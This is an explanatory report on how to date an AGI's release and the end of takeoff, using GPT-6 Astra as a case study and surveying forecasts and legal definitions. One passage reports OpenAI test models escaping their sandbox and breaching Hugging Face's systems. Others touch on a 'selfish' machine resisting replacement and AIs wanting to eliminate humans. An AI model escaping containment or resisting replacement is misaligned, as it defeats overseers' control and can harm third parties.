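# When an AGI Counts as Released, When Takeoff Ends, and Whether a System That Is Not Yet Superintelligent Will Become So

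## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most of the thinking people do, about as well as a typical person. Many researchers expect AGI to speed up AI development, and they call the burst of progress that might follow "takeoff". If progress goes far enough, takeoff ends in superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best human experts at nearly every cognitive task. But progress may stop short of that, or older systems may stay in use, so when takeoff ends there could still be an AGI that is more capable than most people but not superintelligent. Whether such a system would probably become superintelligent later by improving itself is an open question.

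The answer depends on where takeoff starts and stops, and so do many forecasts. Two forecasters who share every belief about the future can give different chances of a catastrophe between the release of AGI and the end of takeoff if they define that end differently. Suppose both put the risk at 2% for each year of the period, a figure made up for this example. One ends takeoff when AI is plainly smarter than the top human geniuses, which both expect four years after AGI. The other ends it when AI could advance technology by a century in a single year, which both expect ten years after AGI. The first will answer about 8% (1 − 0.98⁴) and the second about 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰).

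The two waiting times are not made up. They are the medians that the essayist Scott Alexander gives in *My AI Opinions* (2026), counting from an AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He is much less sure of the longer one: he sees a 25% chance that it takes under two years and a 25% chance that it takes more than fifty. His own odds of disaster hang on yet another event, a "point of no return" after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. Alexander puts a 20% chance on the first AIs past that point wanting to do so, and his median for reaching it is, again, ten years after AGI. So a forecaster who closes the period at the genius mark may leave most of this danger outside it. (Medians of separate estimates don't fix the order of events in any one future, so "may" is as strong as this gets.)

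Crowd forecasts show the same spread. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, the user casens (2021) asked in *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* how long it would take to get from a weak form of AGI to the first superintelligent AI. In October 2025 the crowd's estimate was 32.6 months. For a superintelligent "oracle", a system that only answers questions, the estimate was 22.4 months from the same start.

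The opening date varies just as much. Metaculus runs separate questions on a "weakly general" AI and a "general" one, and its forecasters have at times put their arrival about three years apart. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed AI experts using a much stricter definition, on which AGI is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. By the time an AI met that definition, much of what other people would call takeoff would already have happened. The word "release" matters too, because a developer can use an AGI for its own work before any outsider can, and a catastrophe during that internal use would come too early to count.

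### AGI, self-improvement and takeoff

Below, AGI means a system that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as a typical human. For example, an employer could use such a system as a bookkeeper one month and a paralegal the next, and it would do both jobs at least as well as a typical person with the same training. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, use nearly the same threshold, the median human's performance on most cognitive tasks. They expect the first system that reaches it to be superhuman at many things already, because today's models are. The essay *Four Phases of AGI* traces a good deal of fruitless argument to people using "AGI" to mean different things, from a chatbot to a mind beyond human comprehension.

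Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the process in which AI does part or all of the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, lists some small steps already taken in this direction. In 2022, for example, AI designed a more efficient way to multiply matrices, the operation that makes up most of the arithmetic in training an AI system. The process becomes recursive when the systems that benefit from one such saving go on to find the next. Ord uses the term broadly, to include cases where humans still do almost all the work and cases where they do none, whether the loop fizzles out or explodes.

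*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* describes an older picture of how AI would reach superintelligence, in which a single program rewrites its own source code again and again and gets there before any human can step in. The present-day version is a gradual loop in which thousands of researchers and AI systems work together, and the AI takes over coding and simple experiments first.

The community site LessWrong defines takeoff as the process by which an AGI goes from some threshold, often "human-level", to being superintelligent and able to control the fate of civilization. A "hard" takeoff takes minutes, days or months, while a "soft" takeoff takes years or decades. For example, a takeoff would be hard if an AGI that matched a typical office worker in January had a descendant that outclassed every living expert by June. On a strict reading of this definition, a process that stops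 before superintelligence is not a takeoff. Rival definitions tie takeoff to the pace of progress instead, so it can end with or without superintelligence.

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the best-known account of an "intelligence explosion" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that could far surpass every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design better machines than people can. Good argued that an intelligence explosion would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would therefore be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in Santa Clara University's *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*). Ord observes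 that the argument relies on a step Good left implicit, which is that the design process repeats. The first AI builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better at building AI than the one that built it.

Good's 1965 argument starts from a machine that far surpasses every human at everything. Such a machine is already superintelligent, so the argument is about what happens after superintelligence arrives and does not show that a weaker system would get there. His earlier versions started with less capable machines. *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) required only a machine "good enough" to design a better one. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) proposed first building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at many times the expense, one with that of a baby, and then, for a little more money, a baby Newton.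 People would educate this last machine, teach it how it works, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good guessed that the date would be 1978. The argument leaves open how good the first machine must be and whether a system at that level would keep improving.

### Two bars for superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, defined a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. People usually take this to mean a comparison with the best individuals. A system would qualify if it outdid the leading mathematicians at mathematics, the leading lawyers at law, and so on through nearly every field. AlphaGo plays the board game Go better than any human, but it falls far short of this definition because it can only play Go.

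Genewein and colleagues set a much higher threshold for superintelligence. A system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and it should need no more than about a tenth of the time. The experts' work adds up to hundreds of thousands of years, about as much as an entire specialised research field or a large corporation can provide. The experts are limited to the technology of 2010, because people with unlimited technology could always match a superintelligence by first building one of their own. Genewein and colleagues also considered calling a system superintelligent once a large group of humans could add nothing to its performance. They dropped that definition, partly because it would raise the threshold still further if people learn to amplify their abilities with AI.

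Their reference point is the Legg-Hutter score, a theoretical measure that defines intelligence as an agent's average performance over all computable tasks, with more weight on the simpler ones. On that measure, intelligence is a continuum, and AGI and superintelligence are two rough regions of it with a large gap between them. They do not claim that either region starts at a natural boundary.

An AI could outclass every living biologist and still be unable, on its own, to outproduce the field of biology. It could count as a superintelligence by Bostrom's bar, which would make takeoff complete, but it would not yet meet the DeepMind bar. *Four Phases of AGI* gives a reason to think the two bars are far apart. Large corporations and governments employ anywhere from hundreds of thousands to tens of millions of people, so an AI that beats one person may be many orders of magnitude short of one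 that beats an institution. But software is easy to copy. Genewein and colleagues allow a single superintelligence to consist of millions of instances working in parallel, and a crowd of brilliant AIs might clear the higher bar without any of them improving if they coordinated well enough. How well they would coordinate is unknown.

Below, "superintelligence" without a qualifier means the lower bar, which is being far better than the best human experts at nearly every cognitive task. An AGI that doesn't meet this bar is a pre-superintelligent system.

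### Models and lineages

In the question "Will this system become superintelligent?", "this system" is also ambiguous. It can mean a model or a lineage. A model is one fixed set of trained weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the system responds. A lineage is the series of models that a developer, or the AI itself, builds from it. GPT-4 is a model, while GPT-3, GPT-4 and its successors form a lineage. People often blur the two in everyday speech. They say that ChatGPT has got much better since 2022, although OpenAI has replaced old weights with new ones under the same name rather than improved any one set.

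So a lineage can become superintelligent without any model in it changing. Ord counts an AI as self-improving whether it improves its own files or builds an entirely new system. That makes sense for forecasting the pace of progress, since either route produces better AI. But the difference matters a lot for the fate of a particular system, as Good had noticed by 1962. He suggested that a "selfish" machine might not wish to design a much better machine to replace itself, and proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.

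A model with fixed weights can still achieve more if its owner uses more computing power to run it faster, let it work longer on each problem, or run more copies of it. Whether that could ever make it superintelligent depends on which of the two bars for superintelligence applies, because extra copies help most when the system is compared with an organisation.

### Two ways to outlast takeoff

A surviving system is a pre-superintelligent system that is still running when takeoff ends, or that someone could run again. A stored system counts as surviving because, as Genewein and colleagues point out, digital systems can halt for any length of time and then resume, and a backup preserves their memories as well as their code. An AGI stored on a disk for ten years could resume unchanged, though it would no longer be among the most capable systems.

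Such a system can be in two different positions. In a stalled takeoff, progress falls back to its earlier rate or below before anyone has built a superintelligence, and the surviving system is the best there is. Good allowed for something like this in 1962, when he wrote that people might have to settle for machines that were "merely fantastically useful", though he thought it more likely than not that no such ceiling existed. *Four Phases of AGI* distinguishes people who expect AI to level off near the human range from those who expect it to level off somewhat higher, where humans could still control it, and describes the second view as rarer. What happens next to the surviving system depends on what caused the stall, because a shortage of chips or electricity may ease in a few years, but a real limit on what further research can achieve would not.

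In a completed takeoff, the surviving system exists alongside a superintelligence. It might survive for ordinary reasons. *Four Phases of AGI* suggests that people will want to keep human-level systems for quite a while because these systems fit into a human workforce and are easier to understand. They would also become very cheap, which would make a superintelligence a poor choice for routine tasks they can do adequately, such as sorting invoices. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of running a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. If that trend holds, a job costing $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. But they warn that much useful work may come to require larger and more expensive models.

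The likely answer may differ between the two positions. After a stall, nobody has yet shown that superintelligence is possible, and the surviving system is the obvious one to improve because it is the best available. After a completed takeoff, superintelligence is known to be possible, but it is uncertain whether anyone, including the superintelligence, has a reason to upgrade the older system when a better one exists. The older system may even be a direct ancestor of the superintelligence without having become superintelligent itself.

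People give three main answers to this question. The first is that the surviving system will become superintelligent, because an AI that can do AI research will keep improving itself or its lineage until it does. The second is that progress may stop permanently at a level above the typical human but below superintelligence. The third is that a successor will replace the surviving system, which will stay much as it was, so the superintelligence will be a different system.

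## When an AGI counts as released

The date of an AGI's release depends on which systems count as AGIs and which event counts as the release. People disagree about both. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September 2026, is a good test case. OpenAI's president suggested that it might be AGI, the makers of a leading benchmark declined to call it that, and OpenAI gave people access to it in stages.

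### Which systems are AGIs

By the loosest definitions, AGI has been available since 2024. *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of the online essay *Keep the Future Human*, uses "human-competitive" AI, or "weak" AGI, to mean general-purpose AI that performs tasks at an average human level. It gives OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 as examples. The chapter reserves "full" AGI for a system that can do essentially every human cognitive task at least as well as top experts, and it lists no existing example. A forecaster who writes only "AGI" could mean either weak or full AGI.

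Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" framework, first presented in 2023, ranks systems against skilled adults. "Competent" AGI performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, "Expert" AGI at the 90th and "Virtuoso" AGI at the 99th, while "Superhuman" AGI outperforms everyone. "Emerging" AGI ranks below all of these, and METR's *AGI*, an overview by an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes it as matching unskilled people. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), the AI systems of about 2024 had reached only the Emerging level. This report's working definition of AGI (most cognitive tasks, at least as well as a typical human) is close to Competent if "typical human" means someone with the training the task requires.

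OpenAI's charter, published in 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is hard to apply. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, notes that the charter doesn't specify which tasks qualify or what "most" means. (Language models drafted most of the report's text, and its authors checked and revised it.) Unlike most other definitions, the charter's also doesn't exclude physical work.

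Around the start of 2026, the commentator Dean Ball claimed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met the definition in OpenAI's charter. Ajeya Cotra disagreed in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence because Opus 4.5 could not yet do some useful things that people do, such as running a vending machine at a profit. She thought better prompts or supporting software would not fully fix this. AI agents still lagged behind people at learning on the job and at flexible long-term memory, which she thought explained why they beat experts at one-shot tasks but failed more often at long, open-ended projects.

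Cotra tries to avoid the term "AGI". She proposes a different milestone, a self-sufficient AI population, meaning AIs that could go on making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human died. They would have to run the power stations, repair the buildings, mine the quartz and make the chips. She thinks it more likely than not that such a population will exist within ten years. This milestone would come much later than AGI on most definitions, and it depends on how widely people deploy AI as well as on what AI can do. Its advantage is that people who use the term are less likely to mean different things by it.

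*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and co-authors, bases its threshold on the tests that psychologists use on people. To count as AGI, an AI must match or exceed a well-educated adult in both the breadth of its abilities and its skill at each. The paper divides intelligence into ten domains, including reasoning, memory and perception, and gives each up to 10 points. A total of 100% means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27%, with zeros in four domains. GPT-5 scored 57%, according to figures that Sarma and colleagues quote, and long-term memory was among its serious weaknesses.

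A total like this can hide a gap, and *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) shows how much the method of averaging matters. On general knowledge, GPT-4 scored 100 in four subjects and 0 in the fifth, culture. The ordinary average of those scores is 80. Their geometric mean (the fifth root of their product) is zero, or 6.3 if 0.0001 replaces the zero. GPT-5 scored 50 on culture and 100 on the other four, so its ordinary average is 90.0 and its geometric mean is 87.1. GPT-4 therefore looks much further from AGI on the geometric mean than on the ordinary average. But either average reaches 100 only when every score is 100, so the choice affects how close a system seems to AGI, not whether it qualifies.

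Another gap in the psychometric definition matters more for dating an AGI's release. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition doesn't specify whether prompted performance is enough. An AI that does each task well after a person has set it up might pass, although it could not hold down a job.

Forecasting platforms need criteria that somebody can check, so they use odd combinations of tasks. Metaculus's question about a "weakly general" AI requires a single system that can pass a fairly easy version of the Turing test, answer at least 90% of a set of trick questions about pronouns, do well on the mathematics part of the SAT, and learn the old video game Montezuma's Revenge from less than 100 hours of play. A chatbot could win a mathematics prize and still fail because it couldn't learn the game. The question about a "general" AI requires the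 system to pass a harder Turing test and exams, solve programming problems, and assemble a complicated model car. Astra fails the model car task however well it reasons, because it produces text and has no robot body.

The strictest definitions exclude every current system, more or less by design. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), requires AI to be better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so one such occupation where people stay ahead is enough to delay AGI. METR's definition, which is nearly as strict, requires an AGI to be able to take over almost all non-physical work and do it as well as an expert, even on complicated projects that last for months.

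A 2023 survey of AI researchers, which Sarma and colleagues discuss, shows how much the choice matters. Respondents gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The medians are 69 years apart, although the two events sound nearly identical.

### The contract that once defined AGI

For several years, the definition of AGI also affected how long Microsoft would keep its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. Microsoft had received those rights in return for investing in OpenAI, and they were to lapse once OpenAI achieved AGI. The definition in OpenAI's charter was too vague for a contract. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) cites a December 2024 report by the news site The Information that a 2023 agreement had replaced it with a financial threshold. Under that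 agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

A profit test is easier to check than one based on "most economically valuable work", but it measures commercial success rather than capability. A fairly limited AI could pass it with enough customers, while a much more capable one could take years if competitors drove prices down.

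In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). They amended the agreement again on 27 April 2026. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is now non-exclusive, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). None of the published terms depends on AGI. Willison infers from the phrase about technology progress that the AGI clause no longer applies, and he is probably right, though the announcement doesn't say so. If so, the best-known contract that depended on the arrival of AGI no longer does, and no panel has to rule on whether Astra is AGI.

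### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September 2026. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI president Greg Brockman told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI. On whether Astra marked AGI's arrival, he said, "I think it might be about this model." He ended with "Welcome to the AGI era," but left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

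Much of the argument since then has been about one benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions in which the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. Humans can solve all of them. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested Astra with two harnesses (the software that connects a model to a task). Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which gives every company's model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes the model selects. It scored 99.9% with the other, which lets a model use the memory features its developer built for it, including hidden reasoning that persists from one step to the next. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* makes this gap its main complaint about OpenAI's claim, and adds that OpenAI revised five of its published metrics after the launch.

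The higher score is still an achievement. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, using its developer's memory features, needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. Before the benchmark's launch, ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to keep distinguishing humans from AI. But it declined to call Astra AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove this. The games are closed worlds with fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. ARC Prize also believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, which Astra did not do.

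The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures fluid intelligence and the ability to adapt efficiently, which is only part of what people mean by AGI. He doubts that there will ever be a single test for AGI, because the "G" stands for "general".

Astra is a serious candidate for an AGI on the working definition, but the published evidence doesn't settle the matter. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports scores of 96.0% on a test of graduate-level science and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work. The lower score is hard to interpret without knowing how a typical trained person would do on the same tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) argues that existing tests in general lack robust comparisons with human performance, and that they also don't cover the full breadth of human cognition.

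Disputes of this kind could easily outlast takeoff. Genewein and colleagues raise the possibility that AI will bring a series of large changes rather than one big step, though they also think progress might run into limits by the end of the decade. If the changes do come as a series, there may be no single day on which doubters and believers both see the line crossed. Two conventions help. First, a system's release date doesn't depend on when people agree that it is an AGI. If a consensus forms in 2028 that Astra was an AGI, then the first AGI came out no later than September 2026. Second, a "system" includes the software that a model needs in order to qualify. If a model falls short of AGI on its own but reaches it a year later, when somebody builds a better memory for it, then the AGI is the combination, dated from when the combination was released.

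### Which event is the release

Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages that forecasters tend to conflate. A capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it. Later it becomes part of widely used products, and later still it has measurable effects on productivity, jobs or security. The intervals between stages vary widely. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity across the sector took two to four decades to respond, while ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. "Release" falls somewhere between when the capability first exists and when it is widely used, and at least five events in a model's history could serve as its date.

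The earliest candidate for the release date is the end of training. This date suits questions about what is technically possible and when, but it is hard to determine. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a form that EU law requires, indicates that some of the training data was as recent as 6 August 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day, describes evaluations of Astra that the company had run over the previous few days. Training and testing therefore overlapped, and nobody outside OpenAI could have named the day the model was finished.

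Then the developer's own staff start to use the model. The date of internal use suits questions about self-improvement and accidents, because from then on the AI can work on its successors and can do damage. OpenAI told business customers, in a second post also titled *GPT‑6 Astra*, that it had rolled the model out internally "weeks before launch". In one example from the post, engineers used Astra to find a memory problem that was slowing down Codex, the company's coding tool, in a test environment. The fix cut the delay in each turn of a session by a factor of 25 and raised peak memory use by about 30%. The engineers were using AI to improve a tool with which people build AI, though this is a long way from an AI designing its own replacement.

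Next, the developer gives selected outsiders access. For the first time, people with no stake in the developer's claims can try the model on their own problems, and customers can misuse it. General availability follows, and is a suitable definition of release for questions about jobs, prices and widespread misuse. The developer may later publish the weights, though many never do. Anyone with enough hardware can then run or retrain the model, and the developer can't withdraw it. This affects whether a system outlasts takeoff, because a model stored on thousands of private disks is very likely to survive.

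### What the law and the forecasters use

Forecasters and legislators have each had to choose one of these events. Metaculus asks when the first general AI will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". An announcement is easy to date, but a developer could announce an AGI without letting anyone outside the company use it.

The European Union's AI Act (2024) defines two relevant terms. "Placing on the market" is the first time a provider supplies an AI system or general-purpose model for distribution or use in the Union in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. "Putting into service" means supplying an AI system to a user for its first use, or using it oneself in the Union for its intended purpose, so it can cover some internal use. Both terms are limited to the Union, so a model that its developer offered only in America would have no release date under either.

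California's SB 53 (2025) comes closest to the working definition. It defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Giving a model to a company for its own work therefore counts as deployment, but giving it to a company to test for the developer does not.

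The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 went further. It defined "deploy" as using a frontier model or making it foreseeably available to third parties, with exceptions for training, development, evaluation and legal compliance. Under that definition, a developer whose marketing staff used a new model to edit videos had deployed the model, even if no outsider had ever seen it. The governor signed the Act in December 2025 on terms that brought it closer to California's law, so the June wording is more useful as an example of a broad definition than as a guide to developers' current obligations.

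### Dating Astra

Astra's history is documented well enough to test the definitions. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in the model, meaning roughly that it might find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human guidance. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company also paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model met the critical threshold and said that it would be available soon. A limited set of organisations got access on 3 September, and paying ChatGPT users and developers got it over the following days.

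| Definition | Date for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| End of training | Unclear; probably not before 6 August 2026 |
| Internal use | Weeks before 3 September; exact day unpublished |
| RAISE Act, 2025 wording | The first ordinary internal use, so again weeks before 3 September |
| Metaculus's "publicly announced" | 7 August or 3 September, depending on how much an announcement must show |
| SB 53's "deploy" | 3 September |
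| EU "placing on the market" | 3 September, the date that OpenAI gives on its EU form |
| Working definition | 3 September |
| General availability | Within days of 3 September |
| Published weights | None |

The dates differ by only a few weeks, so the choice between them hardly matters for Astra. But two complications in choosing a date could matter a lot for another model.

Some outsiders had evidently used Astra before 3 September. The launch announcement quotes several companies on their results, and one of them, the legal AI company Harvey, refers to its "early testing" on complex legal tasks. It is unclear whether this counts as use for their own purposes, because the companies were evaluating the model partly for OpenAI's benefit and partly to decide what to do with it in their own products. The distinction adopted here is a sensible one based on SB 53's exception. A trial mainly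 for evaluation doesn't count as release, but paid work for a client does. If one of the testers delivered an Astra-written contract to a client in August, Astra was released in August under the working definition.

The other complication is that OpenAI did not release all of Astra's abilities on 3 September. The public version may have the same weights, but it refuses advanced cyber tasks, such as writing a working exploit to prove that a flaw is real. OpenAI planned to give a small group of testers access for that kind of work first, and to widen access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. For most questions about AGI this can be ignored, because a system that refuses one category of task can still do most cognitive tasks. It would matter if a developer released an AGI that refused to do AI research, because only the company could then use the ability that drives takeoff.

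### Two harder cases

Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. If release requires general availability, the model was never released. Under the working definition, it was released on the first day that one of those organisations could use it for its own work, and the same is true under SB 53. Under the EU's rules, the answer would depend on whether Anthropic supplied the model to anyone in Europe.

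The working definition seems to give the better result here by counting the AGI as released, even though ordinary subscribers can't buy it. Dozens of organisations with an AGI can do a great deal of good or harm, and they can tell the rest of the world whether the developer's claims are true. But this sense of "released" is weaker than the one most people assume, and anyone who uses it in a forecast should say so.

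GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to classify. The Wall Street Journal reported in late September 2026, in a story relayed by Reuters, that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release after internal safety tests. Because OpenAI had built the model, its capabilities first existed on some date, but it has no deployment date under SB 53, no EU market date and no release date under the working definition. Under the 2025 wording of the RAISE Act, it would count as deployed if OpenAI's staff had ever used it for ordinary work.

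Suppose a shelved model like this one were the first AGI. The period covered by a forecast about the time "from the release of AGI to the end of takeoff" would not start until some later model came out, and by then the shelved model might have spent months working on its own successors.

### The case for dating from internal use

That possibility is the most serious problem for the working definition. A company that builds an AGI capable of AI research has good reasons to use it for that research before selling it. Sarma and colleagues observe that legal, regulatory or strategic constraints could keep such a system inside the company for some time. Meanwhile, its copies could be improving the next model, which would improve the one after. In an extreme case, the developer would reach superintelligence before releasing the original AGI.

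If an AGI counts as released only when it is released to the public, a forecast could miss the dangerous period entirely. For example, a developer might start using an AGI internally on 1 January, have a superintelligence by 1 October, and release the old AGI as a cheap product on 1 November. The time from release to the end of takeoff would be minus one month. Someone asked for the chance of a catastrophe in that period would have to answer zero, even though the danger was in the nine months between 1 January and 1 October.

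An incident that came to light in July 2026 showed that internal systems can be dangerous in practice. OpenAI models in testing escaped from their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Astra was not involved, but in *Path to Astra* OpenAI accepts that an AI with advanced cyber skills could cause harm through its own misaligned actions, even without a malicious user, during internal development as well as external deployment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that rapid progress in the company's internal research had made safeguards at every stage of training more urgent.

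The release date works better than the date of internal use, mainly because outsiders usually can't tell when internal use began. For Astra, OpenAI has said only "weeks before launch". A forecasting question needs a date that people with no access to the company can establish, and a developer who wanted to hide an AGI would be especially unlikely to provide one. Internal use also tends to begin gradually, with a few engineers trying a model before the rest of the company gets it.

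Customer misuse, effects on most jobs, and independent checks of whether the system is an AGI all begin at release, when outsiders get access. Self-improvement continues afterward, since a released model can keep contributing to its successors for as long as the developer finds it useful. OpenAI's summary of Astra's training data lists GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 among the models that generated synthetic data for it, and presents them as models already on the market.

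The better reply to the objection is to record both dates. Internal use should count from the first day the developer's staff use the system for work other than training or testing it. Developers could easily supply this date. OpenAI says a model such as Astra has to pass an alignment evaluation before internal use, so the company presumably knows when Astra passed. If a developer gives only a vague answer, a range will do. For example, "weeks before launch" implies that Astra's internal use began no later than about 20 August. SB 53 already requires large developers to send California's government summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and a date would be a small addition.

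If both dates are recorded, each forecast can start from the one that fits its question. A forecast about jobs or prices should start from release. A forecast about catastrophe should start from internal use, or at least state how much risk the earlier period adds. For a model like Astra, that period may add little. At the 2% a year assumed in the example about the two forecasters, six weeks of internal use would add about 0.2 percentage points. This assumes that the risk is spread evenly over time, and the objection is that it may not be. If a developer never releases its AGI, the release date would be left blank, but a forecast about catastrophe could still start from the date of internal use.

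## When takeoff begins and when it ends

A forecast about the period from an AGI's release to the end of takeoff needs a start date and an end date, and the end date is harder to determine. People have defined takeoff by how intelligent AI systems are, how fast the world economy grows, how much human work AI could do, and who could seize power. Some of these definitions describe periods that don't overlap.

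### From human level to superintelligence

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defines takeoff as the transition from human-level intelligence to superintelligence. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one lasts months or years, and a slow one lasts decades or centuries. For example, if a developer built a human-level AI in January 2027 and a superintelligence in January 2029, the takeoff would be moderate. Bostrom cared about the duration because it limits how people can respond. Governments could react and researchers could test each slightly stronger system before building the next if takeoff lasted decades, but not if it lasted a few hours.

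Both the start and the end of takeoff are vague. Cotra, in another post in Planned Obsolescence, calls the terms "AGI" and "superintelligence" very slippery, and Bostrom's book gives two possible endpoints. One is an AI that outdoes the best individual experts. His categories of takeoff length use a far higher threshold, a *strong* superintelligence with a level of intelligence "vastly greater than contemporary humanity's combined intellectual wherewithal". If an AI passed the lower threshold in 2029 and the higher one in 2035, a takeoff that began in 2027 would have lasted either two years or eight.

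The word "contemporary" is also a problem. If it refers to the people alive at the time, together with whatever AI they use, the threshold rises as AI improves. A system that would have far surpassed the people of 2014 might never meet it. Genewein and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting their human experts to the technology of 2010.

### Growth in world output

In 2018 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test of takeoff speed that doesn't require measuring intelligence. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. If the one-year doubling comes first, the takeoff is fast. To double in four years, output has to grow by about 19% a year. At 3% a year, doubling takes about 23 years, so even a slow takeoff would be an enormous economic upheaval.

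Christiano's test sorts takeoffs into two kinds but doesn't define when they begin or end. The natural choice is to count from the start of the first four-year doubling to the end of the first one-year doubling.

His labels have also misled people. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* complains that many readers take "slow" to mean "far off", and proposes "smooth" and "sharp" instead. A slow takeoff in Christiano's sense is a smooth one. It could easily reach superintelligence sooner than a sharp one, because developers would be using AI to build better AI throughout. In a sharp takeoff, they would not seriously do so until near the end.

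Output is easier to measure than intelligence, but it may be a poor guide to what AI can do. One commenter on the essay doubted that the world economy would grow even 25% a year before very superhuman AI existed, if AI improved mainly through better software and nobody deliberately slowed it down. In that case, economists would see almost no sign of takeoff in Bostrom's sense until it was over. Output could also double every year while AI capabilities stood still.

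Other economic definitions have similar problems. The economist Robin Hanson expects AI to make the world economy double in a matter of months, but he doesn't expect any single project to outpace the rest of the world. The researcher Tobias Baumann would track the share of world economic activity that comes from autonomous AI systems, which avoids having to say when AI reaches "human level". But it is unclear how to measure that share if competition makes AI so cheap that the companies selling it earn very little.

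### The share of work that AI could do

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, puts the start of takeoff much earlier. In the report, takeoff begins when AI could readily automate 20% of people's cognitive work, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020, and ends when AI could readily automate all of it. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to adapt their work to the AI, and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. AI counts as able to automate work only if there is enough computing power to run as many copies as the work requires, so an AI that can do a bookkeeper's job would not meet the definition for bookkeeping if only a thousand firms could run it at once.

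Davidson calls the 20% mark "fairly arbitrary". A mark of 5% would be too low, because a single success such as self-driving cars might reach it, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy. At 20%, AI could add about $10 trillion a year to world output. (World output is about $100 trillion, roughly half of it goes to human labour, and a fifth of that half is $10 trillion.)

Davidson estimates how long takeoff would last by dividing a distance by a speed. The distance is the extra "effective compute" needed to train an AI that can do all tasks rather than a fifth of them. Effective compute is the number of calculations used in training, adjusted upwards for better algorithms. Davidson's best guess is that effective compute must rise 10,000-fold, though he finds anything from 10-fold to 100-million-fold plausible.

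The speed depends on how quickly algorithms and chips improve and how fast companies raise their spending. If humans do all the research, a simple calculation gives growth of about 3.2-fold a year, so a 10,000-fold rise takes eight years. A more careful model of human investment lengthens this to twelve years. If AI does a growing part of the research in the model, the time falls to five years. Davidson then ran the model many times with inputs drawn from the whole range he thought plausible, and the median was about three years.

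His own probabilities at the time, assuming AGI arrives by 2100, were about 10% for a takeoff of less than three months, 25% for less than a year, 50% for less than three years and 80% for less than ten. He warned that these estimates were still changing.

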